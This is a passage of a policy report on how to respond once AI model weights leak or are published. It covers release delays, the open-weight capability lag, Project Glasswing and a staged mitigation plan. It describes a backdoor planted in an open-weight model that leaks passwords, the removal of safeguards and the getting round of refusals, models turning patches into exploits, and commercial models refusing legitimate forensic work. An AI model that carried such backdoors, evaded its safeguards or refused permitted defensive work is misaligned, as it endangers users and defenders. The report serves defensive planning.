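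The two reports judge the delay differently. In the first, the commissioners considered the length of Auckland's lockdown justified because it gave Māori and Pacific communities more time to get vaccinated. The second found that the lockdown had lasted longer than necessary. The delay is hard to judge partly because those months also did some good. The Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) at the University of Otago concludes that keeping elimination through 2020 and 2021 gave the country time to vaccinate and probably saved lives. By the time infection became widespread in 2022, the main variant was Omicron, which was much less likely than Delta to kill the people it infected.

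New Zealand was therefore right to try elimination and probably right to stop. Its mistake was having no alternative ready when elimination failed. A developer that responds to a leak with takedown requests could make the same mistake. Removal may be realistic in the first hours, but not once the file is on many sites and private computers. If the developer has not decided beforehand what would make it change its aim, it may go on counting deleted files while nobody prepares the people the model could harm.

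The comparison has limits. New Zealand had a sea border and could count new cases every day, whereas files cross borders unseen and nobody can count private copies. Case numbers were also a fair guide to harm, because halving infections roughly halves serious cases, but the number of copies of a model is not a fair guide to the harm it does. Vaccination gives a population some protection against the virus wherever it next appears, but no single measure protects against everything a capable model can do.

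### Where a model differs from all three

The escaped exploit, the fingerprints and the virus could each do harm in a limited number of ways, most of which defenders knew. A general-purpose model can have uses that neither its developer nor its holders have thought of yet. Its holders also modify it, and other models compete with it.

| | Exploit | Fingerprints | Virus | Copied model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
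| What is at risk | Machines with one flaw | People whose prints the thief has | People without immunity | Whatever the model can help someone attack |
| How the danger can grow | Attackers combine it with other tools | Technology makes misuse easier | It mutates | Holders retrain it or find better ways to use it |
| How the danger can shrink | Owners patch their machines | The owners retire or die | More people become immune | Defences improve, or better models replace it |

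The difference in generality matters most for hacking, where the comparison with EternalBlue is otherwise close. Suppose people with a copy of a model use it to find one serious flaw in common software every week, software makers patch each flaw as soon as the attacks start, and many customers take 59 days to install each patch, as they did in 2017. At any given time, attackers could still exploit about eight patched flaws (59 ÷ 7) on many machines. If the model found one flaw a day, they could exploit 59. Each patch would be as good as Microsoft's was in March 2017, but customers would have to install patches much faster to be as safe as they were then.

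Software is also easier to fix than most targets, because its makers can send the same patch to every customer within hours. If a model helped someone design a new pathogen, defenders would have to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

People who hold a model's weights can improve it in more ways than attackers could improve EternalBlue. They can fine-tune the model for a new task, connect it to search tools or give it more time to reason. The people behind WannaCry turned EternalBlue into a worm, and NotPetya's makers added stolen passwords, but neither could make the exploit itself work on a patched machine. Viruses also change, and Delta forced New Zealand to abandon elimination, but researchers could sample patients to see which variant was spreading. A group that improves a model on its own machines can keep the improvement secret, and defenders may first learn of it from an attack.

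Competition between AI developers partly helps defenders. Stolen fingerprints can't be superseded, but developers regularly release models that match or exceed earlier ones. A stolen model that is far ahead of everything public on the day of the theft may be ordinary a year or two later. That copy then poses less danger, although the capability itself remains at least as dangerous because many more people have it.

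Takedowns of one model therefore become less useful over time, while faster patching remains useful. A hospital that installs patches within days is better protected against attackers who exploit the flaws those patches fix, whether they use the leaked model, a newer one or no model.

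## What holding back a release can and cannot buy

A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. Holding them back keeps the decision open, which is a reason to wait even when the model is probably harmless.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop an area of land now or preserve it and decide later, given that development cannot be undone. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit because they can use the new information when they decide. Economists call this benefit option value. Claude Henry showed in the same year that decision-makers who replace uncertain outcomes with their average will take irreversible steps too often.

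Suppose that publishing a model would bring benefits of 100, in any unit, and that there is a 5% chance the model is dangerous. A dangerous model that nobody can recall still brings those benefits but also does harm of 3,000. If the developer could recall it, a recall would limit the harm to 40 but eliminate the benefits. The developer can instead wait until tests show whether the model is dangerous, which reduces the benefits by 5%.

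| Choice | If the model is safe (95%) | If the model is dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, without recall | 100 | −2,900 | −50 |
| Publish now, with recall | 100 | −40 | 93 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | 95 | 0 | 90.25 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing at once is slightly better than waiting if recall is possible, but if it isn't, publishing at once is the worst choice in the table and waiting is the best.

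The numbers are invented, but waiting can be better even when the chance of danger is well below 5%. Without recall, it is better whenever that chance exceeds about 0.17%. At 1%, publishing at once has an expected value of 70, compared with 94 for waiting. A developer that asked only whether the benefits outweighed the risks would still publish at once, because 70 is positive. With recall, publishing at once is better until the chance of danger reaches about 11%.

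Waiting does so well here partly because the tests are always accurate. If they detected only half of dangerous models, waiting would be worth about 18. If they detected fewer than about 38%, the developer would do better never to publish. Real tests are imperfect, and some dangers appear only when many people use a model. A developer can host the model first and publish the weights later, which lets it learn from those users while it can still recall the model.

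Developers have waited very different lengths of time before publishing a model's weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published its largest version 264 days later. Moonshot AI began hosting Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. The developers of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss published the weights on the day they announced the models.

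### When someone else will publish an equivalent

The main objection to waiting is that another developer will publish an equally dangerous model anyway. If so, waiting doesn't prevent the harm and only deprives the public of the benefits of the cautious developer's model.

Publishing adds harm only if nobody else would have published an equivalent. In the same example, a 90% chance that someone else would reduces the expected harm from publishing from 150 to 15, so publishing at once is worth 85. That is much better than never publishing, but still slightly worse than waiting. This objection favours publishing at once only when that chance exceeds about 93%.

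This calculation treats a rival's model as if it came out at the same time. Usually it comes out later, so holding back prevents whatever harm people would have done with the withheld model in the meantime. The amount of harm prevented depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index of general capability. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to its web page *Open-weight models*.

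In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap between leading open-weight and closed models at four to seven months in hacking ability alone. AISI tested each model on simulated company networks and on 70 short tasks, ranging from some suitable for a technically minded beginner to some that usually need an expert. It then compared each open-weight model's release date with that of the closed model with similar results.

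GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

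In the newest test result, from 16 October 2026, Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, as good at hacking as the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

| Who measured | Period | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
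| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, but Epoch AI's later figure comes from different tests, so it can't show whether the gap has widened again. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent of the leading closed models. If a lag of six to seven months held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026.

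The lag between release dates also differs from the time a particular criminal needs to get a capability. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 processors to run it, according to Commey. Few small groups could run it. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier.

Running costs can fall quickly too. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, at the developers' advertised prices.

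Holding back therefore matters most for a developer several months ahead of every open-weight model. The first dangerous release may well depend on its decision, and waiting gives everyone else those months to prepare.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She argues that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls so fast that attempts to stop it from spreading will eventually fail. She wants governments and companies to use the buffer to make society more resilient.

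On this view, withholding a model gives defenders time, which helps only if they use it. AISI similarly describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others have the same capability without safeguards.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 only very briefly. When it announced the model in August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026) reported. It published the weights two weeks later, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, under a licence that lets anyone copy and alter them.

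Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, and wrote in the model's description, *GLM-5.3*, that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The company's tests show why a single figure for the lag can mislead. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, and beat two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks.

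Two weeks was long enough for a few partners to test the model and report some problems. It was probably too short for most other defenders, because a fix protects people only after someone has written it and users have installed it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to create a longer buffer with Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that it considered too good at hacking to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme, announced on 7 April, that gave selected defenders access to the model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

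By then Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to that machine. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The makers of both programs had fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them.

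On 22 May Anthropic reported in an update, also headed *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Most partners were working on their own products, so they could fix what they found without asking anyone.

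Open-source software was harder because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and published the number of flaws at each stage.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Of those, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
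| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include 175 flaws that nobody at Anthropic or its contractors had checked, because some maintainers asked to receive findings directly. About one in seven of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic says the number is low because most reports were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers have before publication, some patches had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers had too much work. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

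The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem, and that Mythos Preview was no better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests contradict at least part of that last claim, since they showed a large jump in hacking ability. But his complaint about the missing details was fair while outsiders had so little to check.

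Almost five months after the launch, outsiders could check more. Writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's updated public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings of all severities, but the ledger contained only 2,736 and marked 202 as fixed. Another 2,096 had gone to maintainers without a confirmed fix. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger's 202.

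The model's severity ratings also look inflated. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The ledger leaves out much of what partners fixed in their own products, so the count of 202 fixes understates the good the programme did. Even so, the programme repaired only a small share of the open-source flaws it had found.

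Anthropic extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have models of similar ability within six to twelve months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools. In October, Anthropic moved the members into a wider scheme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

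Releasing a model only to a few hundred selected organisations keeps it away from most attackers, but also from most defenders. Outsiders can still gain access, as members of a private chat group did with Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

A lag of a few months leaves little room for delay. Suppose a partner finds and reports a flaw on the first day, the maker takes the full 90 days to fix it, and many customers take another 59 days to install the patch, as they did with EternalBlue. Those customers would be exposed for 149 days, or about five months, which is shorter than Epoch AI's latest lag but longer than the low end of AISI's range. Flaws that people were still checking in September could easily remain open after an equivalent open-weight model came out.

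Patches can even help attackers before users receive them, because open-source projects often publish the code of a fix before they send out the update. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack required one click from the victim. A model weaker than Mythos Preview can therefore exploit some of the flaws that a stronger model helped to find, if attackers see the fix before users get the update.

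### The case for publishing weights

Holding back a release also deprives people who mean no harm of the privacy and control that come with running a model locally. AISI points out that some safety research, including work by its own staff, requires access to weights. Having the weights also let outside researchers attack tamper-resistant models and show how poorly many of them held up.

Publishing a model also limits the power of companies that offer theirs only as a hosted service. Commey points out that controlled access protects a developer's subscription revenue and keeps users dependent on the developer, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A developer may therefore prefer more secrecy than is good for society. A company can also be too open, publishing a model to undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse.

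Releasing weights that cannot be recalled protects legitimate users from losing access. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost the model for 19 days. Nobody could have cut off a company running downloaded weights on its own machines.

The best-known recent example of this kind of independence is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in. Its security team wanted AI models to help reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, commercial models refused to help because the team's requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to extract signs of the intrusion and identify the affected credentials. Running the model locally meant that the evidence never had to leave Hugging Face's systems.

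Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the critic Papadatos calls this overstated because, unlike a hospital, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week.

The episode is good evidence that defenders need a model that won't refuse them, but weaker evidence for publishing the most dangerous models, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and still did the work. Commey notes that Hugging Face did not name the commercial models or compare them with GLM-5.2 under matched conditions, so nobody knows how often such refusals happen. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep safeguards on hosted models and that defenders have their own vetted model in reserve.

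Defenders could get that help in other ways. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs to read its own* proposes that a provider verify who is asking and where the logs came from, then make a narrow exception. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops technology for such checks, so it has an interest in their adoption. Commey suggests an emergency mode for known responders, or an unpublished model that runs on the defender's own machines. These options suit large organisations that can prepare in advance. A small company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply, but it could download a published model the same day.

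### Who a delay holds up

Commey's paper combines these arguments in a mathematical model. A laboratory already has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can choose one of four policies:

- Under controlled access, the laboratory hosts the model or approves each user.
- With a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and the laboratory publishes the weights after a fixed time.
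- With safeguarded open weights, it publishes at once and includes safeguards that skilled users can remove.
- With minimally restricted open weights, it publishes at once with almost no safeguards.

Three groups respond to the choice between releasing a model and holding it back. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for an equivalent by stealing weights, imitating a hosted model or using a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers act only if the model is easy to get. Defenders include many small organisations and volunteer maintainers, who may also find an equivalent but usually have fewer ways to do so.

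Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an equivalent. If the rate is λ a year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group has not found one after t years is e^(−λt). The default rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Commey chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

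Publishing a model gives a group something new only if the group would otherwise still lack an equivalent. After one year, the chance of that is 39% for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders, so if the model is equally useful to both, publishing adds more to the defenders' expected capability. When adversaries find substitutes faster, withholding the model can leave defenders at a disadvantage. If a hostile state already has an equivalent, withholding does not limit that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

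Opportunistic attackers, however, would hardly ever find an equivalent on their own, so publishing gives them almost the full capability. The damage they do with it can outweigh what defenders gain.

To compare the policies, Commey adds up the benefits over time and subtracts the harm, which grows faster as attackers pull further ahead of defenders. Publishing weights also incurs a one-off penalty because nobody can recall them. The results below use the default values, and higher scores are better. Commey also ran the calculation for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, such as the speed of each group and the amount of opportunistic misuse, and counted how often each policy came first.

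| Policy | Result with default values | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

With the default values, the best window lasts 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum that the calculation allows. The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the time with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones.

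The changes across each range are more informative. Controlled access is best in only 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when misuse is in the highest. That share falls from 25.3% to 12.9% as sophisticated adversaries become faster at finding equivalents. A developer that wants to justify withholding a model should therefore be able to show that many people who would misuse it could not get anything similar elsewhere.

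The model also gives the chance that a defender-first window works, meaning that defenders deploy protection before adversaries find an equivalent and before the window closes. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find an equivalent at a rate of λ a year, and the window lasts τ years, the chance is μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)). Commey's default for μ is 2.5, an average of about five months to deploy protection. The table also shows a slower rate of 0.5, an average of two years.

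| Length of window | Chance of success, five-month average | Chance of success, two-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Three months | 42% | 10% |
| Six months | 60% | 18% |
| One year | 70% | 26% |
| No limit | 72% | 34% |

The chance is poor at either speed for a window as short as Z.ai's. Extending the window from six months to a year helps much less than speeding up the defenders. Glasswing's ledger suggests that a five-month average may be too short for volunteer projects, although Anthropic may have reported many of the unfixed flaws only recently.

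Three of Commey's assumptions probably make publishing look better than it is. By default, Commey assumes that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. But opportunists do not have to remove the safeguards themselves, because one skilled user can upload an altered copy for everyone, and thousands of such copies already exist. Commey tests values from 30% to 85%, which leaves out safeguards that fail almost completely.

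The model also discounts future harm at 35% a year. Harm five years from now counts about a sixth as much as the same harm today, and published weights may still be in use by then. Commey keeps this rate the same in every combination.

The laboratory in the model also commits to a policy at the start and never learns anything that changes its mind. Commey sets the loss from being unable to recall the weights as a fixed number. In the earlier example, waiting was valuable because the developer could discover the danger before it was too late. A laboratory unsure how dangerous its AI model is has this further reason to hold back, which a comparison of who gets access first leaves out.

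Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find an equivalent and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. AISI and Epoch AI instead measure the gap between release dates. Developers could start to fill in the missing figures by recording when each selected defender got access, when it finished a fix and when users installed it. The Glasswing ledger covers part of this, but not how many users have installed the fixes.

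## What a mitigation-only response would consist of

Withholding a model helps only while the developer still controls its weights. Once the weights are out, nobody can recall the copies, so responders have to limit the harm people can do with them.

### Plans published by late 2026

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US government could detect and respond to three AI emergencies. In the first, a developer loses control of a system that is speeding up AI research. In the paper's plan for the first 48 hours, the government halts the system's development, secures its weights, and brings together AI and national security experts. In the second, a company insider helps a foreign state steal a powerful model's weights. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights, and within months someone finds a cheap way to bypass the model's safeguards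 against helping with biological weapons.

For the theft and the publication, Wasil and colleagues propose prevention instead of a response. They write that once the weights had spread, the government would have few options and might have to coordinate with everyone who held them. They therefore want most of the preparation to go into preventing the loss, for example by locking down data centres or making developers show that a release is safe. That is probably the best use of the money, but officials would still need to know what to do if prevention failed.

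The paper's wider recommendations help a little here. It recommends that the government write plans for particular AI emergencies, decide what would trigger each plan, list whom to call, and practise. The 2024 National Preparedness Report, a federal assessment of the country's readiness for disasters, did not cover AI risks.

Two years later, in October 2026, Senators Cantwell and Rounds were still asking for more basic measures. They urged the Trump administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). They also wanted agencies to use AI more for defence.

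Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.ai address the problem more directly in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones by risk, and tell developers to suspend the release of any model in the red zone. If a model moves into the red zone after publication, they write, "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses", meaning action by the websites that host models, the companies that build on them and society at large. They describe some useful tools but do not assign tasks to particular organisations or set a timetable.

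Responders could assemble a fuller plan from these documents, CISA's playbooks and research on how societies adapt to new technology. Most of the individual measures described here come from those sources, but the order of the stages, the success metrics, the timetable and most of the conditions for closing the response are this report's synthesis.

### What happens to each NIST outcome

After a theft, responders have to clean the developer's network, where the ordinary procedure works, and deal with the copies outside it.

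| NIST outcome | On the developer's own network | For outside copies |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Survives: cut off the intruder | Changes: make new copies harder to get |
| Eradicate | Survives: remove malware, hijacked accounts and exploited flaws | Lapses: nobody can find and delete every copy |
| Restore | Survives: return systems to a known-good state | Lapses: the developer cannot regain exclusive possession |
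| Verify | Survives: check the restored systems | Changes: test whether likely targets can withstand the model |
| Declare the end | Survives: close when the systems pass the checks | Changes: close when a named authority accepts the remaining risk |

After a deliberate publication, only the last column applies.

The ordinary procedure also applies to each victim. If someone uses a copied model to encrypt a hospital's files, the hospital can restore its systems to a known-good state even though the model remains in circulation. Other organisations may have to do the same for years.

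### CISA's playbook for software flaws

CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) contain two procedures for civilian federal agencies. The incident playbook follows NIST's four phases. At the end, the agency sends CISA a completed checklist and a report, and CISA checks whether the agency has taken the important steps and fully eradicated the incident. CISA then closes the case or asks for more work.

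The vulnerability playbook is for software flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and it has four steps:

- In identification, staff watch for reports that attackers are using a flaw, and collect details such as which versions of the software have it.
- In evaluation, they look for the flaw on their own systems and for signs that someone has already used it. They label each system Not Affected, Susceptible or Compromised.
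- In remediation, they usually install a patch. If no patch is ready, they can disable the service, block access to it or watch it more closely.
- In reporting, they tell CISA how far they have got.

By the end, each system is labeled "Remediated" (no longer vulnerable), "Mitigated" (other controls have reduced the risk) or "Susceptible/Compromised" (nobody has acted). None of the steps involves finding or deleting copies of the exploit, so an agency can fix every machine while the exploit remains available for anyone to download online.

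That makes this playbook a better starting point for copied weights than the incident playbook. Responders would try to reduce the number of things the model can damage, and use the incident playbook for each organisation that is attacked. CISA already links the two playbooks this way, since an agency that finds a compromised system during evaluation has to begin incident response immediately.

The vulnerability playbook is an imperfect fit because an agency using it knows which flaw it is looking for and has an inventory of its own systems. With a general-purpose model, responders first have to work out which harmful tasks it can do, then who or what each task threatens. They could then label each combination of task and target, for example "finding flaws in remote-access software, regional hospitals: Mitigated".

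### Six stages

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to look for protective measures. By adaptation they mean reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing what developers build or who can get it. They describe a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. People can intervene at three points after the capability has spread:

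- Avoidance makes the harmful use more difficult or more costly.
- Defence makes it less likely that the use succeeds.
- Remedy limits the damage after it has succeeded.

For example, a criminal might use a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance) and train staff to recognise such emails (defence). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in and sells the files passes on misleading information (remedy).

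A response to copied weights needs these three kinds of measure. It also has to start by identifying the danger, try to slow the model's spread, and end with lasting changes.

| Stage | Who leads | Authority | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish what got out and what it can do | The developer, with a government testing institute | The developer's control of its own copy; in the EU, powers to request information and evaluate models | Days until defenders have a ranked list of dangers |
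| Slow further spread | Hosting sites and cloud companies | Terms of service, contracts, copyright in leaked models, recall requests | New downloads, including altered copies |
| Protect likely targets | Software makers, DNA companies, owners of essential services | CISA directives for US federal agencies; industry regulators | Share of exposed targets protected, and how quickly |
| Detect and attribute use | Police and intelligence agencies | Criminal law and search warrants | Time from first misuse to discovery |
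| Help victims | The organisations attacked, with public support | Laws on breach notification, compensation and image removal | Share of victims reached; time until services return |
| Set a new baseline | An agency that the government has named in advance | Regulations and standards | Whether defences withstand the newest public models |

The stages overlap. Responders can warn the makers of vulnerable software before finishing their tests of the model, and the police may already be investigating an attack when the response starts.

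**Establishing what got out.** The developer has to find out which version of the model left its control and whether its training code or other files went too. It then needs to test the model without safeguards. Concordia AI and Z.ai distinguish four groups of holder:

- Ordinary users run the model as it is, with published tricks for getting round its refusals.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single server.
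- Professional teams can retrain it fully and build software around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and money comparable to the developer's.

Testers should estimate what each group could do. They should also expect ordinary users to gain the abilities of professional teams, because they can download a model that a team has already altered. Someone other than the developer should run some of the tests, because the developer has an interest in reporting that the danger is small. Testers also need to estimate the model's marginal risk, so that defenders don't spend weeks on a danger that existed before the model did.

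**Slowing the spread.** Bengio and colleagues note that websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can write terms of service that allow them to remove models modified for harmful purposes. Finding the altered copies is harder. Besides the forensic tools described earlier, hosts could use a searchable map of public model repositories, which Concordia AI and Z.ai mention as a way to detect variants. When users upload altered versions, the original restrictions on use often disappear.

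Governments may also be able to use export controls, which restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips and rented computing power seem like more promising targets than a file people can download anywhere.

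The developer should offer the model's legitimate users a replacement at the same time as the takedown. Otherwise many of them will look for an unofficial copy, which someone may have tampered with. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight model from Alibaba, using public data and one rented processor. When triggered, the altered model revealed a software project's passwords. Microsoft and Nvidia advise organisations to check a model's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour, because the tests don't show where a file came from. The developer should therefore sign the replacement.

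**Detecting and attributing use.** Concordia AI and Z.ai suggest some indirect signals of what people do with copies outside the developer's control. Companies that host comparable models can see how people try to misuse them, and researchers can watch the altered versions that people post publicly. Anthropic saw the first kind of signal when it found accounts whose activity could support biological weapons development. The same people might also be using an open-weight model, and the techniques they tried on Claude could help investigators recognise similar work elsewhere.

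The United States already has a published division of labour for serious cyber incidents. According to CISA, the FBI leads the investigation, CISA helps to protect systems, and an office under the Director of National Intelligence combines the intelligence. Wasil and colleagues propose a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency and know which officials to tell. Police can often prosecute an attacker without knowing which model the attacker used, but those running the response need to know so that they can tell how much harm the model is doing. They will often have to estimate this, since AI's role in a harm tends to be indirect.

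**Helping victims.** For attacks on essential services, Bernardi and colleagues suggest compensation schemes, backup systems and plans for rapid repair. Hospitals need backup power, for example, and cities can practise restarting the electricity grid. These measures are useful whatever caused the attack. It is less clear who should pay. Concordia AI and Z.ai treat responsibility for harm done with modified open-weight models as an open question. If victims have to wait for a court to decide, very few will get help in time, so governments would do better to pay first and recover the money later from the developer or attacker, if the law allows.

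**Setting a new baseline.** After an ordinary incident, responders try to return to an earlier known-good state, but after a leak of weights they have to define an acceptable state in which the model remains in circulation. A hospital that used to install patches within two months might have to install urgent ones within a week from then on. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a continuing cycle in which people assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. Responders measure the results of the next cycle against the new baseline.

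### Protection for different kinds of harm

Responders need a separate plan for each hazard their tests reveal, because what they protect and how well the protection works vary widely between hazards.

Defenders can respond to cyberattacks in almost the same way they handle other software vulnerabilities. Responders run the leaked model against widely used software, report the flaws it finds to the makers, and press users to install the patches. They should start with software that attackers can reach from the internet and with essential services. CISA can issue an emergency directive requiring civilian federal agencies to act against a serious threat, but the directive does not bind private companies, local authorities or most hospitals. Much of the work would depend on organisations following advice, as it did in England before WannaCry.

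If a patch is not ready, an administrator can usually switch off the vulnerable service in minutes. This protects the system but leaves users without the service, so it suits an office's file-transfer program better than a hospital's patient records system.

**Biological misuse.** Some companies make DNA to order from sequences their customers send. Someone trying to build a dangerous virus may need to order DNA from them, so these companies can help prevent misuse by comparing each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. Concordia AI and Z.ai include mandatory screening of this kind among the measures that make a society more resilient.

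In the published-model scenario in Wasil and colleagues, the model weakens this defence by helping people design agents whose sequences differ from those of known weapons, so an order for one may not resemble anything on the list. Specialists could respond by using the leaked model in a secure setting to produce disguised designs, testing the screening software on them, and improving it. Customer checks would also become more important, since they do not depend on recognising the sequence.

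Screening has to cover nearly every supplier to be useful against determined buyers. If nine of ten companies screen their orders, that might stop careless buyers, but a determined one will go to the tenth. Screening also cannot help once someone has the material. Then the public depends on doctors noticing unusual infections, and on vaccines and treatments that may take months to develop.

**Abusive imagery.** Open-weight image models have already caused harm. Bernardi and colleagues cite sexual images of people made without their consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Defenders have no equivalent of a software patch to protect the people shown, but they can remove the images from websites, prosecute those who make or share them, and support the victims.

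In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives websites 48 hours to remove an intimate image, including an AI-generated one, after a valid request from the person it shows. Websites can also store a digital fingerprint of each image they remove and block new uploads that match. This blocks copies but not newly generated images, which have no fingerprint on record. Like copied weights, privately saved images cannot be recalled. Removal still helps, because the harm to the victim grows with the number of people who see the image.

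A general-purpose model might pose all of these dangers at once, and the organisations that can act on them rarely work together. Software companies, for example, have no reason to know who screens DNA orders. This is the best argument for the AI emergency office that Wasil and colleagues propose, which would prepare the plans and coordinate the agencies that carry them out.

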